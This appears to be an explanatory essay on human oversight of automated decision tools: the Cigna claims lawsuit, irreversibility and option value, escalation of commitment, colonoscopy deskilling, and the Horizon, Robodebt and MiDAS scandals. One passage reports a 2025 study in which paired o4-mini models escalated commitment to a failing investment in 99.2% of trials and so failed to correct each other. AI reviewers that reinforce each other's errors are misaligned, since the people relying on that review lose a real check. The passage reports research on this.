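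The judge allowed some patients to proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits, although Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that the patients could amend them. He also dismissed from the case three patients whose bills, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. The ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

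As of August 2026, the case was scheduled for trial on 30 November 2027. One plaintiff withdrew by joint stipulation on 12 August, leaving two. On 24 August, the parties jointly asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their brief for class certification, which would allow them to represent other patients. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

ProPublica reported that reviewers at Cigna signed thousands of denials together. Automation bias is probably the wrong name for this, because a reviewer working that way has no other evidence in front of her to weigh against the recommendation. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that the team had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers had approved it. If the allegations are true, managers built the lack of scrutiny into the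 process.

### Can human-oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give governments a false sense of security and legitimise faulty or controversial systems that an agency might otherwise have had to reject.

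Suppose a benefits office needs a minister's approval for a decision-support tool. Officials tell her that the tool makes 50 mistakes a month, but that clerks will check every file and catch 40 of them. She approves it, expecting 10 wrong decisions a month. The office then gives the checking to one clerk, and 33 mistakes a month get through. The minister might have refused the tool had she known this, so a promise of review can do harm even when the review prevents some mistakes.

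Green would require an agency to justify a tool before adopting it and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process. Spatola, who also warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", is more hopeful about reforming the reviewer's job. He recommends giving officials enough time and real power to override the system, and testing whether they can still detect failures after months of using it.

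One reply to Green is that poor oversight can still be better than none. Even the overworked clerk prevents 17 wrong stops a month, and claimants would lose that protection if the government removed the duty to review but kept the tool. Green's argument is strongest where an agency would not adopt a system without the promise of oversight.

In the Cigna case, patients can sue partly because their health plans promised that a medical director would decide. That promise may have reassured customers while Cigna did something else, as Green would expect, but it also gave them a standard to enforce in court. Legal duties of oversight can work the same way if someone can find out how the reviews were done.

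Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* points to research in which people working with a highly accurate system did better than people alone but worse than the system alone. One explanation it offers is that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it. In the benefits office, a reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations but overturns 5% of the 950 correct ones creates 47.5 new errors. The total number of errors rises if she overturns more than 4.2% of the correct recommendations (40 / 950). The office might still have reason to keep her, because overpaying one claimant may do far less damage than cutting off another.

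The evidence Green demands would expose both kinds of failure, but a small office would see too few wrong recommendations in a short trial to measure precisely how often a reviewer catches them.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes over the design of the system they were trying to control.

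The clerk who approved 580 files unread could easily end up in this position, because her name is on every one. An investigator who opens a single file will find a payslip that contradicts the recommendation and an approval made three seconds after the previous one, and may conclude that she was careless. The claimant's record doesn't show the decision to assign her 333 hours of work when she had 140 hours to do it.

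An operator with limited control still bears part of the responsibility if she approved a file after reading the payslip, or knew for months that she was approving unread files and told nobody. Removing all blame from operators could also lead to more errors, since the students whom Skitka and colleagues held accountable for accuracy made fewer. Making someone accountable in advance for something she can control is different from looking for someone to blame after an error.

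Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. The California plaintiffs sued two Cigna companies, and the unnamed doctors who signed the denials are not the main target. Officials can also shift blame to the computer. A clerk and her office can even shift blame at the same time, with the clerk saying that she followed the tool and the office saying that she made the decision.

### Does "automation bias" blame the wrong people?

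The term "automation bias" places the fault in a person's thinking, which can distract from how managers arranged that person's work. *Perspectives on Human Error* distinguishes the "sharp end" of a system, where pilots, nurses and others do the work, from the "blunt end", where administrators, regulators and technology suppliers control their resources and incentives. It argues that an apparently isolated blunder often has many earlier contributing causes at the blunt end. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues argue that a flawed military AI system can cause harm because senior commanders decided to rely on it, even if its operator shows no automation bias.

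Automation bias can occur without pressure from an organisation. The students in Skitka's experiment had no monthly quota and no manager who had bought the software, yet they followed more than half of its wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the same screen. Better management is therefore unlikely to prevent every such error.

In the benefits office, the two explanations account for different errors. Of the 33 wrong stops that get past the overworked clerk, 29 are in files she never has time to open, so training her to resist automation bias would not prevent them. The other four are in files she checks and gets wrong. Automation bias may explain some of those, but so may bad records or complicated rules. An investigator who has only the signed decisions can't tell the 29 from the four. The investigator would also need to know which files the clerk opened, how long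 she spent on each and how many her manager expected her to finish.

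## How an error becomes irreversible

A mistake becomes harder to undo the longer it goes uncorrected, and can eventually become impossible to undo. If a supervisor at a benefits office wrongly approves stopping a claimant's payments, the office can cancel the decision that day with a few keystrokes. If nobody does, the payment fails to arrive ten days later, but the office can still send the money late. After two months, the claimant may have lost her flat.

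### Four forms of irreversibility

Physical harm is the most familiar way an error becomes irreversible. In *Metis AI*, a position paper about computer work that resists automation, Li (2026) gives the example of an oncologist who commits a patient to chemotherapy. The oncologist can change the prescription the next week, but that does not remove the toxic effects of the first dose. Errors in war are often irreversible for the same reason, as with the American strike on Minab in the 2026 war with Iran.

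An error can also become irreversible because other people have relied on it in good faith. As more people do so, a correction would hurt more of them. Li mentions a trader who executes a position. Once the trade goes through, somebody else owns the shares and may have sold them on. In the benefits example, the landlord lets the flat to a new tenant, so the old tenant can get her home back only if the new one, who did nothing wrong, has to leave.

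A third form is lost evidence, including evidence that never comes into existence. An employer who turns down a good candidate, for example, never sees how well she would have done the job. The employers that used pymetrics could find out which recommended candidates turned out badly, but not which of the people behind the other 41.8% of applications would have done well. No later investigation can recover that information, because those people never did the job.

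An organisation also loses evidence when wrong outputs replace true entries in the records that staff use for later decisions. If the benefits office checks nothing and only five of each month's 50 wrongly stopped claimants appeal, 540 false entries build up in a year. The office could then recheck the year's remaining 11,940 stops at £10 each. If the checks still caught 80% of the errors, each error found would cost about £276, not much more than the £250 at the time of the decision. But payslips go missing and claimants move away, and if late checks therefore caught only 20%, each error found would cost about £1,100 and 432 false entries would stay on file.

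The fourth form, lost ability, is usually the slowest to develop. After years with a tool, an office may have no staff who can do the work without it, so it can't stop using the tool even if it learns the tool is faulty. This may not harm any particular claimant directly, but it removes a way of correcting the other errors.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how to decide whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. The owner can put off building but can't restore the wilderness afterwards. An owner who expects better information later should therefore require more than a positive expected gain before building, even if indifferent to risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

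Economists usually call the benefit of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only if the commitment is irreversible, the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more. If the office will know no more about a claimant next month than it does today, waiting has no value of this kind.

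Suppose that rightly stopping a payment saves £100, that leaving it in place saves nothing, and that a wrong stop does £1,500 of permanent damage. Acting on a recommendation at once is then worth, on average:

0.95 × £100 − 0.05 × £1,500 = £20

A proper check costs £10 and reduces the share of wrong stops from 5% to 1%, so checking first is worth:

0.95 × £100 − 0.01 × £1,500 − £10 = £70

A manager who compares stopping the payment with never stopping it will calculate that stopping is worth £20 and never stopping is worth £0, so she will stop it. Her arithmetic is correct, but she gives up £50 a file because she did not consider investigating before she decided.

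The answer changes if the office can completely repair a wrong stop for £100:

| Wrong stop | Act at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent damage of £1,500 | £20 | £70 |
| Complete repair for £100 | £90 | £84 |

The tool and the check are the same in both rows. When repair is cheap, the office does better to act first and correct its mistakes afterwards, provided it finds them. The break-even loss is £250, as in the earlier calculation of when a check pays for itself.

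Irreversibility also raises the accuracy a tool needs before an office should act on it unchecked. If an error does £1,500 of permanent damage, checking is worthwhile when the tool is wrong at least about once in 120 recommendations. If the error can be repaired for £100, a check pays for itself only when the tool is wrong at least once in eight.

Option value can justify only so much caution. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example with permanent damage, perfect information would be worth £75 a file, the whole expected loss from wrong stops, so a check that cost more could never be worthwhile. The paper also finds that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a decision-maker can choose partial development. A benefits office may have a similar choice, for instance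 if it can withhold part of a payment.

Li draws a stronger conclusion from Arrow and Fisher, and from later work by Dixit and Pindyck, who compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Li argues that AI systems that maximise expected value will tend to take irreversible actions too early. But the calculation that favours checking also compares expected values. A system that can recommend only "stop" or "continue" will leave out the value of waiting, and its designers can correct that by adding "find out more" as a third choice.

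### When delay does the permanent harm

Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD notes that both benefits and costs can be irreversible. Money spent on a fishing fleet, for example, is hard to recover because the boats have few other uses. With pollution, the cautious choice may be to act immediately, because a government can relax its controls later if they prove unnecessary but may not be able to restore an ecosystem that has collapsed.

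Suppose the benefits tool also recommends emergency grants of £500 each, 5% of them wrongly. A check that catches 80% of the wrong ones saves £20 a file on average (0.05 × 0.8 × £500). If the check delays the money by a week, and 2% of the entitled claimants lose their homes as a result at a cost of £5,000 each, the delay costs £95 a file on average (0.95 × 0.02 × £5,000). The office should pay the grants at once and try to recover the wrong ones afterwards.

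Li also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed a "heuristics of fear" that gives disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. This is little help when both choices could end in catastrophe. If a doctor waits for a test result before treating suspected sepsis, the patient may die, but treating immediately may cause a fatal allergic reaction. To choose, the doctor has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

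The reply is weaker for the 1,000 stops, because a short delay there mostly means the office pays some people for a little longer than it should. If the permanent damage is £1,500, checking is still better unless the delay costs more than £50 a file.

### Detection and commitment

Information is useful for preventing an irreversible error only if it arrives before the point of commitment. Suppose the benefits office takes 30 days on average to detect a wrong recommendation, and that an undetected error is equally likely to come to light on any given day. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of errors found before the action takes effect on day *t* is:

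1 − e^(−t/30)

The table applies this to the month's 50 wrong recommendations, assuming that nobody checks them specially:

| Action takes effect on | Share of errors found in time | Found in time | Found too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 15% | 8 | 42 |
| Day 10 | 28% | 14 | 36 |
| Day 30 | 63% | 32 | 18 |
| Day 60 | 86% | 43 | 7 |

A tool can therefore make errors harder to undo without making more of them. If the office used to need 60 days to stop a payment and now needs 10, 29 more errors a month pass the point of commitment before anyone notices. To find 86% of errors in time, as it did before, the office would have to cut its average detection time from 30 days to five. Speeding up detection is usually much harder than speeding up decisions, because a computer can make decisions faster, while detection may depend on a claimant opening a letter and finding the right payslip.

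The formula overstates how many errors the office catches in time because it assumes that every error eventually comes to light. If only five of the 50 ever do, waiting 60 days catches about four. The formula also assumes that detection can begin before the action, but many claimants may learn that something is wrong only when their money fails to arrive. In that case, moving the stop from day 10 to day 60 only delays the discovery by 50 days. Holding periods therefore do little unless somebody looks for errors while they last.

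### Escalation of commitment

Correcting an error after it is discovered may mean admitting that an earlier decision was wrong. People sometimes respond to bad results by investing more in the decision that caused them, which researchers call escalation of commitment.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's financial executive. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) describe the set-up in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. The executive first invests $10 million in one of two divisions. Five years later in the story, the executive learns how that division has performed and divides another $20 million between the two. Some participants made the first investment themselves, and others inherited it from a predecessor. Participants were most likely to put more money into the original division when they had chosen it themselves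 and it had done badly.

The head of the benefits office might respond similarly if she chose the tool. Suppose she spends 30 days defending it each time somebody reports an error. If stops take effect on day 60, the office has time to correct only the errors found in the first 30 days, so the share it corrects in time falls from 86% to 63%. If stops take effect on day 10, it corrects none in time.

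Spending more on a failing project is sometimes justified. Suppose the office has spent £500,000 on a faulty tool and could fix it for another £100,000. If the repaired tool would save £150,000, the office should pay for the repair. If it would save only £60,000, the office should abandon the tool. The £500,000 is gone in both cases and should not affect the choice.

Management researchers have often described escalation as one of the most robust errors in decision-making, but recent attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's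 result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the 2021 failure and a 2022 study with mixed results.

People who know the work may also behave differently from students. Geologists who considered oil-drilling scenarios became less willing to fund another well as the number of dry wells increased, perhaps because a dry well is evidence about the next one.

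Most of the research on escalation took place outside real organisations. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested two of the usual recommendations for managing escalation in a working organisation and found only conditional support for them. Personal responsibility probably makes some managers cling to bad decisions, but it may not do so in any particular office. Managers may also persist for reasons that the experiments leave out, such as wanting to seem reliable to colleagues who dislike changes of plan.

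Barkett and colleagues gave versions of Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini model. Working alone, the model gave an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million to a failing division it had chosen itself and $5.18 million to one that a predecessor had chosen, the opposite of the pattern among Staw's students. When two models discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one model decided and the other only advised.

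This is a reason not to assume that a second AI reviewer will correct the first, although the evidence comes from one 2025 model and an invented investment problem. In another version, the model played an executive who was going through a divorce and whose stock options depended on a failing division. It gave that division an average of 69% of the money. That result is less informative because the prompt gave the executive reasons to be attached to the division, and the model may just have been playing the part.

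### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to a human operator. The operator then spends most of the time monitoring the system, which is tiring, and no longer practises the skills needed when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems may need more training than before, because their interventions are rare but crucial.

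In the benefits office, a clerk who used to decide every claim herself would have seen many ordinary payslips and a few strange ones. With the tool, she may examine only the cases it can't handle, which are the hardest, and she has less experience of easy cases to compare them with. If she also approves most recommendations without opening the file, she may lose the skill that makes her check worth £10.

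### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of such a loss is a Polish field study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after four centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system was on for some days and off for others, and the lower figure comes from the AI-free days in the first three months. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

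The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall reflects a loss of skill, doctors overlooked adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. But their data show only a drop in detection, which has several other possible explanations.

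The centres became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left room for more patients from the centres' waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers could not test whether doctors hurried because they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The reason for the colonoscopy was also unknown for more than a third of patients.

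Chance may have exaggerated the fall in detection rates. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 percentage points, while the two that started near 22% dropped much less. If a centre has an unusually good three months, its next three months will probably look worse even if nobody's skill has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the possibility.

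The results with AI are harder to explain by a loss of skill alone. On days when the system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without AI before it was introduced. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised the original rate to about 34%. Either the doctors' skill had declined so much that AI made up only half the loss, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because doctors' skill had already declined in the comparison groups. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

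Detection of the most serious growths also did not decline. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight afterwards. There is no sign of harm in these numbers, but they are too small to rule it out.

### Whether the skill comes back

Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

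| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before receiving it. The inexperienced doctors did not do significantly better either, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They had gained many months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

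The trial does not rule out a loss among the experienced doctors. The confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so a fall from 28% to about 23% is compatible with the data. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. During the period when researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the loss would be reversible, but it could still harm patients while the tool is in use, especially when the tool fails without warning.

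The effect may be different for people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told *Scientific American* that more research is needed to confirm the loss of skill and that it has no established solution.

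An organisation can lose an ability even if each of its employees keeps their skills. The benefits office needs at least 2.4 full-time clerks to check all its recommendations properly. If it has kept only one and then discovers that the tool is faulty, it can't go back to careful decisions at the same volume, however good that clerk is. It has to recruit and train others first, and until they are ready it must either leave claimants waiting or keep using the tool.

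## Administrative computer systems whose errors lasted for years

An organisation can fail to correct an error even when it has years to do so. British post offices used Horizon to keep their accounts, Australia used Robodebt to raise debts against welfare recipients, and Michigan used MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud. All three systems kept harming people after good evidence against them had appeared.

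Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS were not decision-support systems in the strict sense. Horizon produced records that people treated as proof, while Robodebt and MiDAS often decided cases automatically. Automation bias can therefore explain only part of what went wrong.

### Horizon and the missing money

Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run most British post offices under contract to the Post Office, a government-owned company. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the shortfall.

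A software fault could create an apparent shortfall when no money was missing. Suppose a branch receives £2,000 in cash and the system records the delivery twice. It now expects £4,000, so the subpostmaster appears to have lost £2,000. Counting the cash again doesn't help, because the error is in the record. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

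Auditors, investigators, prosecutors and courts had trusted those accounts for two decades. Some subpostmasters covered the shortfalls from their savings. Others signed accounts showing cash they didn't have, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, while the BBC counts more than 900 wrongly accused. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. It had not finished reviewing those cases by July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

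Much of the evidence against Horizon came from the subpostmasters. One person blaming the computer proves little, since a thief might do the same, but theft is a much less plausible explanation when hundreds of people in different towns make the same complaint. The Post Office dealt with them one at a time, however, and each court saw only the case in front of it.

In July 2013 Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, reported defects that had affected 76 branches. That month Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the company, warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in court without disclosing bugs he knew about. People who had already been to prison did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

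According to The Independent, the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams concluded that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. Responding to the inquiry's first volume, the company's chair, Nigel Railton, accepted that the Post Office had not listened to postmasters and said that many people had made harmful choices over two decades (Post Office, 2025).

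### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's records difficult to challenge. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the Law Commission's advice, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't.

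Without the presumption that computers work correctly, prosecutors might need an engineer to vouch for every phone bill and till receipt. A defendant can rebut the presumption, and the prosecution then has to prove the machine was reliable. But to find evidence of a fault in Horizon, a subpostmaster needed error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office held, and she might not have known what to ask for.

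The presumption also encourages people to confuse how often the system is right with how often the shortfalls it reports are real. Suppose a system produces monthly accounts for 10,000 branches, and one account in 10,000 shows a false shortfall. The system is right 99.99% of the time, but it still creates 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 12, half of all the shortfalls are false. A court trying a subpostmaster needs to know what share of shortfalls are false, and a witness can truthfully testify that the system is 99.99% accurate without giving that figure.

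Keeping the old rule might not have prevented the convictions. The House of Lords had decided in 1993 that the person vouching for a computer didn't have to be an expert, so the Post Office could probably have found a witness to say that Horizon worked. Full disclosure of known faults would have helped defendants more. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

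### Horizon's redress

The High Court found Horizon faulty 20 years after its introduction. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing many others by statute. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began in September 2020 and gained the power to compel witnesses when it became statutory in June 2021. The first volume of its report (2025), published in July, covered only the human impact and redress. In June 2026 Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest would appear in September at the earliest, and that the police were waiting for it before recommending any criminal charges.

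By 30 September 2026, some 14,000 people had received about £1,731 million in redress, an average of roughly £124,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Their losses varied widely, though, from small sums of money to a prison sentence and the loss of a business. The government had settled 87% of the claims it had received.

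The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) summarises a parliamentary report that found fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days against a target of 30, and fully assessed claims took 450. The Ministry of Justice had quashed 611 convictions under the 2024 Act, but 174 people had not answered letters asking about theirs. A lawyer for claimants suggested that trauma and mistrust left many unable to deal with the letters. Fujitsu had accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute to the cost of compensation but had not yet paid anything.

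The government intends full redress to match what a civil court would award, following a recommendation set out in the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025). This amount is hard to calculate where records are missing. The department's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* describes a new process for such cases. The evidence must still show that a Horizon shortfall more likely than not took place, so some people whom the Post Office pursued using its records now struggle to claim because of the missing records.

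Compensation cannot undo the worst losses. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide. Others died before receiving compensation, according to the inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with tax records, which showed their total income for a period but not when they had earned it. The scheme spread that total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging.

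Consider a worker who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13:

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Pay per fortnight under averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

She claims benefit only in the fortnights when she has no work, and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging treats her as having concealed A$1,000 each time. Suppose, using invented rates, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$200, so the method calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

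If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the tax record would have shown the same A$26,000. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to ask for payslips, but it can't establish a debt. Robodebt did ask recipients for more information, but if they failed to explain the discrepancy, the department treated the averaged figure as correct. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, notes that some of the supposed overpayments went back to the financial year 2010–11. People therefore had to find payslips from years earlier.

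In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach stated that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each, partly by taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts. Unlike the worker in the example, some of these people were found to owe at least as much as the government had recovered when officials recalculated their debts properly. Even in those cases, the government had no legal basis for claiming a debt from averaging alone.

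### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful?

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services questioned averaging, advising that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was advised in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, the draft Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal without a change in the law.

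This account comes from the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which Beach quotes at length. The former judge Catherine Holmes led the commission in 2022 and 2023. She found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. She called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words the prime minister quoted when he released her report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

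The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the part that became Robodebt. Officials who objected to averaging would therefore have been objecting to the source of most of the savings. Morrison had also promised to be a "welfare cop", and Holmes described managers in both departments passing down pressure for savings.

After the debt letters went out, tribunals repeatedly ruled that income averaging could not establish a debt. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017. He recalled thinking officials "can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

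Holmes considered it apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but it continued for almost three more years. She said that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for running it in early 2017, used the media in ways that discouraged criticism, and she called his use of information about welfare recipients an abuse of power. She also found that officials had obtained a report from the Ombudsman by deception. Morrison and Tudge rejected her criticism of them.

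### The second Robodebt settlement

The government first settled a class action over Robodebt in 2021, for A$112 million. Justice Murphy, who approved that settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) quotes his remark that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up.

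That is often a sensible rule, but Murphy had not seen many of the relevant documents. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government later gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents. These documents led class members to seek a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled before a trial, so no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought the case had grown stronger by 2017, but said that misfeasance is not easily proved.

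On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the original A$112 million. Up to A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest is for legal costs and administration. About 116,000 people have registered. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which might give them much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The last payments are expected in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

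The settlement also covers close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed. One objector pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not afford medical help and so had no medical evidence of what they had suffered. Beach approved the terms despite such objections, but said that no sum could ever be adequate.

### MiDAS and fraud by default

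Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020) calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS ran on decision rules, which the agency called logic trees.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 by post, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if she wrote that she had made a mistake. MiDAS could not determine claimants' intent. It then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began seizing her tax refunds. If the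 refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

Not answering a letter is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters are less likely than honest people to reply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with discrepancies lied deliberately, and 30% of both the liars and the honest people don't reply because they have moved or no longer check their account. A rule that treats silence as fraud would then flag 300 people, of whom 270 (90%) would be honest.

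MiDAS could also spread income evenly across weeks, much as Robodebt did. By its calculation, one claimant earned exactly US$733.45 every week from April to June 2014. The agency charged her US$4,706 for 13 weeks of overpayments, plus a US$18,824 penalty. She later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during bankruptcy proceedings, so her case illustrates the calculation but does not show that she owed nothing.

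### The error rate on review

In August 2017 the agency's parent department published its review of the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The figures, from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), exclude 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved on appeal. (The numbers reversed come from multiplying the agency's percentages.)

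| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That figure applied to findings made by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the computer's findings that had not gone to appeal.

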